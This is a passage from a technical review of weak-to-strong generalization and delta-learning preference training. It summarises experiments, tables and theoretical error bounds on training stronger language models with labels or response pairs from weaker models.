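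Lang and colleagues keep the student fixed and vary the supervisor, which shows the effect of a wider gap. The results are from plain training on weak labels, without the confidence loss.

| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 46% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 45% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 4% |
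| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 18% |
| CosmosQA (reading) | GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 21% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 21% |

On SciQ and CosmosQA, the student recovered about the same share of the gap with either supervisor. It therefore improved on the weaker supervisor by more points, but ended up less accurate than with the stronger one because its labels were worse. On BoolQ, the student also recovered a smaller share of the wider gap. A developer who wants the best student would do better with the best supervisor available, even though this narrows the gap. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of the supervisor's size, because Qwen-1.8B, unlike GPT-2, belongs to the same model family as the student.

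Lang and colleagues recovered more of the performance gap by using weak labels selectively. They trained the student to predict whether it could already answer a question correctly, and used its own answer as the label when it probably could. For the remaining questions, they adjusted each weak label toward the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, PGR rose to 65% on SciQ and 15% on BoolQ. Training the student to make this prediction requires other datasets with correct answers, which would be harder to obtain for preferences.

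### A bound on the student's error

A group of theoretical results relates the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its supervisor:

student error ≤ supervisor error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the average disagreement between the two models, and ε is a correction. It may seem odd that disagreeing with the labels should help, but a student that copied its supervisor exactly would have no misfit and no gain. For squared error, the reason is a line of algebra. Let g be the correct value for a comparison, T the supervisor's prediction and S the student's. Then

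(g − T)² = (g − S)² + (S − T)² + 2(g − S)(S − T)

Averaging over comparisons and rearranging gives

student error = supervisor error − misfit − 2 · average of (g − S)(S − T)

The last average is positive if the student tends to move from the supervisor's prediction toward the truth without reaching it, and negative if it tends to move the wrong way or overshoot. The correction ε limits how much a negative average can raise the student's error. If the supervisor's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.05 and ε is 0.02, then the student's error is at most 0.17. If ε is 0.06 instead, the limit is 0.21, so the student may be worse than its supervisor.

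Earlier versions of the bound gave no usable formula for ε. They also assumed that averaging any two prediction rules available to the student gives a third available rule, which is usually false for neural-network classifiers. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed that assumption by averaging over repeated training runs as well as over data. For squared error, they obtained

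ε = 2 · √E[(g − S)²] · √E[(S − T̄)²]

Here T̄ is the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced this student. Suppose the correct value for A's chance of being better is 1, and a supervisor would rate it at either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability, depending on the data sample it was trained on. The supervisors' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13 on average. If both supervisors would produce the same student, and that student predicts 0.7, then S equals T̄ and ε is zero. The student's squared error is 0.09, which equals the supervisors' average of 0.13 minus a misfit of 0.04.

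The remaining error in this example is shared by the two supervisors, since both predictions are too low. Averaging removes only the error that varies between training runs. If every small model trained on a dataset learns to favour long answers, the average supervisor favours them too, and a student that matches it has the same bias.

A developer also can't use the bound to predict whether a student will improve. Measuring the misfit doesn't require correct labels, but measuring ε does, because ε includes the student's error. A student that disagreed with its supervisor at random would have a large misfit but also a large ε.

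### Whether the student has to be larger

Xu, Yao and colleagues worked out the effect of the student's size in a simple regression model with fewer weakly labelled examples than input dimensions. As the student grows much larger than the supervisor, ε goes to zero while the misfit falls to a positive limit, B(1 − γ), where B is the variance of the supervisor's weights and γ is the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. If B is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, the student's error ends up 0.1 below the supervisor's. In this model, a very large student is therefore certain to improve on its supervisor, but making it even larger doesn't increase the improvement.

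The student doesn't have to be larger than the supervisor either. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave both the same linear model and training rule, and trained each until it fitted its data perfectly. The student could still outperform its supervisor if the number of weak labels fell in a certain range. Below that range it learned too little, and above it the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors. When they gave the student more features than the supervisor, whichever was scarcer, labels or features, determined how much of the supervisor's error reached the student. These results are for linear models, though Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large study of language models in which adding supervisor-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

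Xu, Yao and colleagues' experiments on preferences also show that a larger student can do worse than a smaller one. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and the standard cross-entropy loss, a 7-billion-parameter student reached 68.5% on HH-RLHF and a 14-billion-parameter student reached 66.0%. With a different loss, both reached 69.2%, so the larger student's disadvantage came from how it trained on the labels.

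When the supervisor is unsure, that loss uses reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction. A label close to 50% gives the student almost no signal under ordinary cross-entropy. To test the reverse version, Xu, Yao and colleagues moved all of the supervisor's labels close to 50% without changing which answer each one favoured, and the student stayed accurate. In practice, an unsure supervisor is also wrong more often, so the test makes uncertain labels look more useful than they are.

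### How much pretraining the student needs

The student's ability to correct its labels depends on pretraining, which doesn't appear in the bound. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models pretraining explicitly. It assumes that the correct answer depends on a single direction v* in a high-dimensional space, and that pretraining finds the strongest direction v in its data. The match between pretraining and task is ρ = |v · v*|, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The student starts from an estimate of v and then trains on weak labels.

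They prove that there is a region around v* in which training pulls the student toward the correct direction even though the labels are biased. A student is inside it if its correlation with v* is at least some threshold τ. For pretraining to place the student there, the match has to satisfy, apart from a small safety margin,

ρ ≥ τ · √((αλ² + 1) / (αλ² − 1))

where α is the number of pretraining examples per dimension and λ is how strongly v stands out in the data. If τ is 0.7 and αλ² is 9, ρ must be at least 0.78. With eleven times as much data, αλ² is 99 and the requirement falls to 0.71. More data brings it closer to τ but never below. If pretraining has found a direction unrelated to what people prefer, more of the same data won't help.

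The bias in the supervisor's labels, φ, must also be at most μ√((1 − τ)/2), where μ measures how strongly training pulls toward the truth. The limit on the student's final error contains a term 2φ²/μ², so halving the supervisor's bias cuts that term to a quarter. A student that starts from random weights fails on hard tasks of this kind even with correct labels, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost unrelated to v*.

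The theorem is better support for the existence of a threshold than for any particular value of it. It guarantees success only for students that start close to v*, with a maximum angle of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the model's activation function, but in simulations students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. The theorem also bounds the student's distance from the truth but doesn't compare it with the supervisor's, so a sufficiently good supervisor could still be better than its student. In the simulations, well-initialised students quickly overtook the supervisor and then slowly fell back toward its level, which is a reason to stop training early.

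Yao and colleagues then looked for the threshold in real models, using 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, they trained only a linear layer in the student, using preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor of the same family. On HH-RLHF, the earliest students did worse than their supervisor, which for Pythia meant roughly the first 15 checkpoints. Accuracy then improved, passed the supervisor's and levelled off. Even the earliest students had almost seven times as many parameters as their supervisor, so parameter count alone wasn't enough to beat it. O'Brien and Lewis's results with half-trained amateurs also suggested this.

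Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, though they also describe the improvement as progressive. They found that a checkpoint's success correlated with how well a linear classifier could detect concepts in its representations, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on a harmlessness dataset. Some of that correlation is expected, because the student was itself a linear classifier on those representations.

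### A change of preference dataset

A student could beat its supervisor on one dataset by learning patterns that don't apply anywhere else. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three preference datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained on each dataset in turn and tested on all three in its group. The helpfulness datasets are the helpful half of HH-RLHF; HelpSteer3, in which several annotators grade each comparison; and UltraFeedback. The harmlessness datasets are the harmless half of HH-RLHF; PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares safer with less safe responses; and RAIL, which applies several criteria for responsible AI.

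The supervisor was trained on half of the training data with its original labels. It then labelled the other half for the student with the probability that each response was better. The ceiling was the student's base model trained on original labels. The supervisor, student and ceiling were all reward models. The pairs were Llama-3.2-1B supervising Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B supervising Qwen3-8B. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from its own training dataset. The last column gives the student's average lead over its supervisor on the two datasets it wasn't trained on.

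| Training data | Family | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Lead on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 3.1 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | Llama | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 4.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 3.2 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | Llama | 70.0 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 1.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 85.9 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 2.5 |
| RAIL | Llama | 89.2 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 2.2 |
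| HelpSteer3 | Qwen | 75.7 | 72.7 | 79.2 | 0.1 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | Qwen | 71.1 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 5.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen | 77.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 2.5 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | Qwen | 71.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 1.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 1.6 |
| RAIL | Qwen | 89.3 | 88.8 | 92.0 | 1.6 |

The Llama students all beat their supervisors on the original dataset, but three of the six Qwen students did worse than theirs. The distance between supervisor and ceiling correlates only weakly with the student's gain, at about 0.2 over the twelve rows, and even that is probably inflated because both quantities subtract the supervisor's accuracy. On HelpSteer3, for example, the Qwen supervisor was 3.5 points below the ceiling, but the student scored 3.1 points below the supervisor.

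PGR is unreliable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen's ceiling was only 0.08 points above its supervisor, so a gain of 0.82 points gives a PGR of about 1,000%. Accuracy typically varied by half a point or more between training runs, which makes that percentage meaningless. In five of the twelve rows, the student did better than the ceiling. One possible reason is that the supervisor's probabilities smooth out some of the noise in the original labels.

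### What fails to transfer

The student mostly kept its advantage over its supervisor on unseen datasets, though much of what both had learned failed to transfer. Of the 24 combinations of student and unseen dataset, the student beat its supervisor in 22 and tied in one. Its average lead was 2.4 points on unseen datasets, compared with 1.2 points on the original ones. Le and colleagues conclude that success on the original dataset can hide a failure to transfer, and accuracy did fall sharply in some cases. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 went from 75.7% there to 54.4% on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, not far above chance, while its supervisor's accuracy also fell, to 53.0%.

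Their breakdown of the errors supports this reading. They compare the student with a strong model trained on original labels from the dataset used for testing, and split the shortfall into two parts. The first is the drop from training on a different dataset from the test set's, even with original labels. The second is the additional drop from using weak labels. In the HelpSteer3 example, a Llama model trained on the original labels from the helpful half of HH-RLHF scored 72.6%, and one trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 61.0%. Changing the dataset therefore lowered the score by 11.7 points, and using weak labels lowered it by another 6.6.

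That was an unusually bad case for weak labels. On average, the student fell short by 6.37 points on unseen datasets. The change of dataset accounted for 5.22 of those points and weak labels for 1.15. On the original datasets, the student was 1.01 points below the ceiling. Weak labels therefore lowered performance by about a point in either setting, and better labels from the same dataset wouldn't have prevented the larger loss from changing datasets.

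Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student's representations toward features of one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty when the student's representations of a response move away from those of the original pretrained model. It reduced the average shortfall on unseen datasets to 5.45 points and the part due to weak labels to 0.23. The student also slightly outperformed the ceiling on the original datasets. However, the ceiling models were apparently trained without the penalty, which might have helped them too, so the 0.23 may combine the harm from weak labels with the benefit of the penalty.

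Anchoring didn't always help. When the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, its accuracy on the helpful half of HH-RLHF was 2.6 points below its supervisor's, and changing the penalty's strength didn't fix this. The confidence loss gave mixed results. With it, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.1 points below its supervisor on the original dataset but about 8 points above it on each of the other two.

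The datasets differ in their prompts, who wrote the responses and how annotators judged them, so the experiment can't show which difference matters most. Response length is one candidate. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the helpful half of HH-RLHF. The preferred response is longer in 56 to 59% of comparisons in the three helpfulness datasets, but only 34 to 43% in the harmlessness datasets. A supervisor that learned from helpfulness data to favour longer responses, and relied on length alone, would be wrong about harmlessness more often than right.

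### Combining several supervisors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested that change from helpfulness to harmlessness. Its supervisors learned from one distribution and then labelled data from another, on which the student was trained and then scored. The shift therefore affected the labels, whereas Le and colleagues' supervisors labelled data like their own training data. In a preliminary test with images, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

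Their method, RAVEN, combines the predictions of several weak models and learns how much to trust each one:

label = θ₁ · prediction 1 + θ₂ · prediction 2 + θ₃ · prediction 3, where the weights θ add up to 1

Suppose three supervisors give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, the label is 0.63. If RAVEN lowers the third weight to 0.1 and splits the rest equally, the label becomes 0.79. RAVEN alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the student to bring the label and the student's prediction closer together.

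An untrained student could give the most weight to whichever supervisor shares its mistakes, so RAVEN starts by keeping the weights equal and training the student only on examples where all the supervisors agree. In the image experiments, the student usually gave the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, even though it was trained without ground-truth labels.

For preferences, Jeon and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B models to supervise Qwen2.5-7B, and trained the student with a form of DPO. GPT-4o judged the results.

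| Win rate | Helpfulness to harmlessness | Harmlessness only | Summaries to human-like chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 59.8 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| Student, one supervisor | 61.4 | 61.5 | 67.9 |
| Student, three supervisors, equal weights | 62.7 | 61.4 | 68.1 |
| Student, RAVEN | 64.0 | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Ceiling | 67.0 | 67.0 | 83.0 |

RAVEN gave the best student in all three settings. In the first two columns, supervisors trained on helpfulness seem to label harmlessness about as well as those trained on harmlessness. But the student had three times as much data in the setting with the shift, and with equal amounts the shift might have made the student visibly worse.

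The three weak models differed only in their random seeds. Equal weighting averages out the differences between them, as in the example with predictions of 0.9 and 0.5. Learned weights can improve on this by favouring the best model. No set of positive weights can remove an error that all three models make equally. Supervisors trained on different data would share fewer errors, and RAVEN also beat the other methods with such supervisors in the image experiments.

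### Very small annotators

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, kept a single supervisor and varied how much each of its labels counts. They trained a small model as a reward model on part of a human-labelled dataset, then used it to score the two responses in each remaining comparison. Its confidence is the difference between the two scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.2 means a 55% chance that the higher-scoring response is better, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. If those probabilities are accurate, about 45 in 100 labels are wrong when the difference is 0.2, compared with about 12 in 100 when it is 2.

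Afzali and colleagues first trained the strong models on only the labels that the weak model was most confident about. A 125-million-parameter OPT model labelled preferences for a 1.3-billion-parameter one, and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model did so for a 7-billion-parameter one. This worked substantially better than training on all the human labels. On HH-RLHF and on its harmless half, even training on all the weak labels gave better results than training on human labels.

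Confidence-weighted preference optimisation keeps all the weak annotator's labels and gives more weight in the loss to those the annotator is more confident about. With human labels for 20 or 30% of the data, the student outperformed a model trained by DPO on human labels for all of it. The advantage remained when the student also trained on the comparisons used to train the annotator.

A model with 125 million parameters can replace human annotators without judging better than they do. It learns what many annotators' choices have in common, so its labels may be more consistent than individual choices, each of which includes some personal taste and carelessness. Its confident labels are also likely to come from comparisons with an obvious difference, which are easier to learn from. None of this would help with a bias in its confident labels, and its confidence could be misplaced on a different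 dataset.

Afzali and colleagues found that smaller and mid-sized students benefited more than large ones. The gain therefore shrank as the gap between annotator and student widened, although larger students may also have had less to gain from any labels.

### What carries over to likelihood ratios

When a developer uses a likelihood ratio to label comparisons, the ratio takes the supervisor's place, and the theory applies to the target model in the same way. The target needs pretraining that matches the task, and it can correct scattered label errors more easily than systematic ones. Labels from Mistral pairs worked well for a Llama model, for example, partly because of what Llama had already learned. The theory does not establish which two models should form the ratio.

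The importance of the supervisor's own skill doesn't carry over as directly to likelihood ratios. Jeon and colleagues found a strong correlation between a weak model's accuracy on the new images and its student's accuracy. But when Feng and colleagues used ratios from two mathematics pairs, the more skilled pair had almost no advantage. A ratio gives the student only the difference between two models' judgements, rather than the whole judgement of a single supervisor. ConG is a partial exception because its weak model also writes the training text.

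Confidence weighting should work with likelihood ratios, and Kim and colleagues already gave less weight to uncertain ratio labels. But the margin between two responses' ratios is a less reliable measure of confidence than the difference between their reward-model scores, because long responses and extremely improbable tokens can both inflate the margin. A developer would need to correct for both before treating a large margin as a sign of a confident label.

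Implicit rewards also lose accuracy on new data, and Le and colleagues' method of splitting the drop in accuracy by cause could show why. Comparing a tuned pair of models with a pair tuned on the new dataset would separate the effect of the dataset from the limits of the likelihood ratio. If most of the drop came from the dataset, as it did for their reward models, a wider gap between the two models wouldn't recover the lost accuracy.

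## Training on responses from a stronger and a weaker model

A likelihood ratio can shape a target model even if nobody calculates it. A developer can collect responses to the same prompt from a stronger and a weaker model, label the stronger model's response as preferred and the weaker model's as rejected, and train the target on such pairs with DPO. The labels depend only on which model wrote each response, not on a comparison by a person, reward model or judge.

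### How sampled responses carry the ratio

Suppose we have two responses to a prompt, A and B, and know that one came from the strong model π_s and the other from the weak model π_w. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that A came from the strong model is

P(A from π_s) = π_s(A) π_w(B) / [π_s(A) π_w(B) + π_s(B) π_w(A)]

Dividing the top and bottom by π_s(A) π_w(B) gives

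P(A from π_s) = σ(log[π_s(A)/π_w(A)] − log[π_s(B)/π_w(B)])

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the log-likelihood ratio as the reward. In the first worked example, the log-ratios of A and B were 6 and 2, so the probability that A came from the strong model would be σ(6 − 2), or about 98%.

DPO fits the Bradley–Terry reward that best explains its labels. At DPO's exact optimum, the target model therefore follows the same transfer formula used when a small tuned pair guides a larger model, with π_s and π_w as the pair and 1/β as the exponent. With β = 0.1, this adds ten times the log-ratio to the target's log-probabilities before normalization.

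The developer needs only the text of the responses, so the two models can have different tokenisers, and their probabilities can be private. Real training falls far short of this optimum because each prompt usually has only one pair of responses. Sampling settings also change the ratio. A temperature of 0.2 multiplies the differences between a model's token log-probabilities by five. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, each model has only one possible response per prompt, so the labels show the direction of the difference but not its size.

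The derivation also shows that the strong model's response has a higher log-ratio than the weak model's, on average by KL(π_s ‖ π_w) + KL(π_w ‖ π_s). Every difference between the models adds to this margin, whether or not people care about it. If each term is 0.1 per token, the margin over 300-token responses is 60, and the text alone is almost always enough to tell which model wrote it. The target can then fit the labels perfectly just by learning to recognise the stronger model's habits.

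### Controlled experiments

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on two responses that differ in quality can improve a model even when neither is better than what the model already writes. They first tested this using the number of bold section headings in a response as the measure of "quality", because they could control it exactly. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response.

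| Training | Preferred response | Rejected response | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training a model to imitate responses with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81. The DPO-trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. This is strong evidence that DPO learns which direction to change a feature rather than the level of that feature in the preferred response. It also shows that DPO can push a feature much too far, because the labels don't indicate when to stop.

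In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues used two models with a real difference in skill. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer 50,000 prompts, then used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. Because the strong model is also the one being trained, the optimum has the same form as O'Brien and Lewis's score for contrastive decoding. The gain from DPO is small, but it probably depended on which model's answers were preferred, since reversing the preference lowered the average.

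They also removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the remaining pairs with DPO raised its average from 57.8 to 59.0, while SFT on the preferred responses lowered it to 54.0.

### Matching a dataset made with stronger models

The large-scale test used Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers built its preference data with much stronger models. They collected responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model and the same prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, but used responses from two small models and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code, reasoning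 and instruction following, and the target model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Preference data | Stronger model's average | Weaker model's average | Target's average | Target on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
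| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Training on the best small pair worked slightly better than training on the original data, even though GPT-4o rated the pair's preferred responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The target model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark here closest to human preference, reached 36.1%, compared with 17.8% for the Qwen model whose responses it had learned to prefer.

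The gap between the two models' benchmark averages doesn't predict the gains. The Llama pair had the widest gap, 16.8 points, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen pair improved the target more with a gap of 11.7. The smaller Qwen pair had almost the same gap, 11.5 points, but gave only a third of the improvement.

Model size was a fairly good substitute for a judge in labeling which response was better. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels in the best dataset, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average score of 62.9, about the same as training on the size-based labels. Training on the Qwen pair's responses also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

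### How the size of the gap affects the gain

Geng and colleagues then built a dataset from each pair of the seven Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In all 21 datasets, the larger model's responses were treated as preferred. Unlike the 221-pair grid, this set has no self-pairs or reversed pairs, which would create a correlation automatically, but the 21 datasets still depend on only seven models. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5, and the gap between two models was the difference between their average scores.

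The target improved as this difference grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The best small pair and the original Tülu 3 data were both above that value, which may explain why they worked about equally well. This is the clearest evidence so far that a wider gap helps, but only up to a point.

Training on two of the datasets made the target worse than it was before. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model, and the rejected ones came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one dataset and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is particularly harmful when both responses are much better than the target's own, because the target becomes less likely to write either. The gap between the models was also small in these pairs, so either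 the small gap or the lowered probabilities could explain the result.

Improving the preferred responses helped mainly when their quality was low. For each model, Geng and colleagues took the best result from any dataset in which that model wrote the preferred responses. Gains were small with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much worse than the target. Once the model writing the preferred responses was about as good as the target, using a better one added little. Taking the best result favours the larger models, since the 72-billion-parameter model could be paired with six others and the 1.5-billion-parameter model with only one, so the larger models' lack of a clear advantage is more convincing. With SFT, by contrast, better responses kept giving better results, and only responses from models stronger than the target helped at all.

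Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with DPO on mathematics problems, always taking the rejected solutions from s1-3B and varying the model that wrote the preferred ones, from s1-7B to the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron. The trained model's mathematics scores barely depended on which model wrote the preferred solutions, but its science and code scores rose steadily as that model became stronger. A judge also rated how logically each step of a solution followed from the last, on a scale of 1 to 5. The preferred solutions' average lead over the rejected ones grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with the largest Nemotron. But the wider gaps included pairs from different model families, so they may also reflect differences other than skill.

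Another experiment by Lee and colleagues makes it harder to attribute all of the improvement to the gap. They took every solution from the same 4-billion-parameter model and paired solutions by whether the final answer was right. The target model scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after training with each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers, including the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Some of the gain may also come from DPO on this kind of text, whichever solution is preferred. Ruling this out would require a version of their scaling experiment with reversed labels, like Geng and colleagues' controls.

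Some pairs in a dataset also help more than others. When Lee and colleagues kept only the 5,000 pairs with the largest judged differences, the target did about as well as with all 16,500. A developer could therefore widen the average gap by selecting pairs instead of changing the models, but selecting them this way would again require the judge.

### Why two weak models can improve a stronger one

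Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a direction in space and classifies a point by which side of a plane it lies on. Let θ* be the correct direction. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*, and α is the cosine of that angle. The student, with cosine α_0, learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with cosine α_c over those of a worse teacher with cosine α_r. On average, each training step moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. A small enough step improves the student if

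(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · s

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. On the right, s is the overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors. It is positive if the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse one. Neither teacher has to be better than the student. If both share the student's errors equally, those errors cancel, just as the weak models' preference for "Sydney" did.

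For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the left side is about 0.096, so s must be below about 0.12. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, the correlation between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors can be as high as about 0.16. Two random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space typically have a correlation of only about 0.02. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs would improve this student.

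The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a simplified preference loss and training that stops before the student overfits to the teachers' errors. Its most important assumption is that those errors are random. Language models learn from overlapping text, so their errors aren't random, and a style that the better teacher uses much more often can reinforce a fault the student already has. The theory also predicts that gains keep growing as the gap between teachers widens, but they plateaued in the 21 datasets.

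### Use in released models

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes open reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that were trained with this method. For the DPO stage, the developers paired responses from Qwen3-32B with worse ones. After DPO, the larger model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 69.1% to 78.6%, above the 75.6% of Qwen3-32B itself. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 75.8% to 81.9%.

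The model got worse at following precise instructions. Its score on IFEval, which checks requirements such as a word limit, fell from 83.9% to 80.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 77.9% to 75.9%. Reinforcement learning later more than made up for both losses. All these figures compare a model before and after DPO, so they show that DPO helped overall but not whether a narrower gap would have worked as well.

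The developers also widened the gap in data that did use a judge. According to slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, they added weak models to the pool of responses, used the worst response as the rejected one, and combined these comparisons with pairs labelled by model strength. Adding a weak model guarantees a poor response to reject, even when the judge finds only small differences among the strong models' responses.

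The slides describe a similar setup for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face introduced in *SmolLM3* (2025). Weights & Biases reports that the model's developers also used synthetic data from Qwen3-32B. Instead of DPO, they used anchored preference optimisation. This method, from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues' *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), gives developers more control over whether each response becomes more or less likely. That could help with the problem in Geng and colleagues' two failed datasets, where the preferred responses became less likely too.

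Both projects used a strong model to generate the preferred responses, although Geng and colleagues found little benefit from using one much better than the model being trained. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, at least, the choice was close to their advice, because the stronger model, Qwen3-32B, was only about as good as the Olmo model on many benchmarks.

### Learning the wrong difference

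Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested what happens when the two models have different habits. Suppose the strong model uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share p_s of its responses, and the weak model uses it in a share p_w. Someone who guesses the preferred response from this feature alone, and tosses a coin when both or neither response has it, is right with probability

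½ + ½ |p_s − p_w|

If the strong model uses bold text in 90% of its responses and the weak one in 30%, guessing which model wrote a response from bold text alone is right 80% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the same bias recurs in every prompt. If the strong model uses more bold text than the weak one in mathematics and less in chat, the two differences may cancel over the whole dataset, but a target model that can tell mathematics from chat can still learn both habits.

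Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B and replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models. They did this with five pairs: two from Qwen3, two from OLMo 2 and one from Gemma 2. They also tried larger groups of models, taking each response pair from two models in the group. The table shows how much each dataset changed the target's average over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

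| Target | Original data, with a judge | Single pairs, average | Seven generators | Nine generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

Single pairs did much worse than the original data for three of the four targets. OLMo 2 1B, the model the prompts were meant for, gained 4.80 points over four benchmarks with the original data and lost 0.14 on average with single pairs. Yet the targets fitted the single-pair labels more easily. Their implicit rewards ranked the preferred response first about 27% more often than with the original data. We would expect this if the targets were learning to recognise the stronger model.

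Length was an obvious clue in some pairs. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's 82% of the time, while the preferred response in the original data was longer 55% of the time. But in the OLMo 2 pairs, the preferred response was longer slightly less than half the time, and training on them still worked less well than training on the original data. For one OLMo 2 pair, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, using 11 features such as bullet points and mathematical notation. The classifier scored a preferred answer higher than a rejected one 83% of the time for that pair and 100% of the time for a second pair of models.

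These results show only that the target could have learned style instead of quality. Curci and colleagues didn't retrain without the style differences, because the relevant features vary too much across such a broad dataset. The original data also differs in more than the number of generators, because a judge chose which of its responses were preferred.

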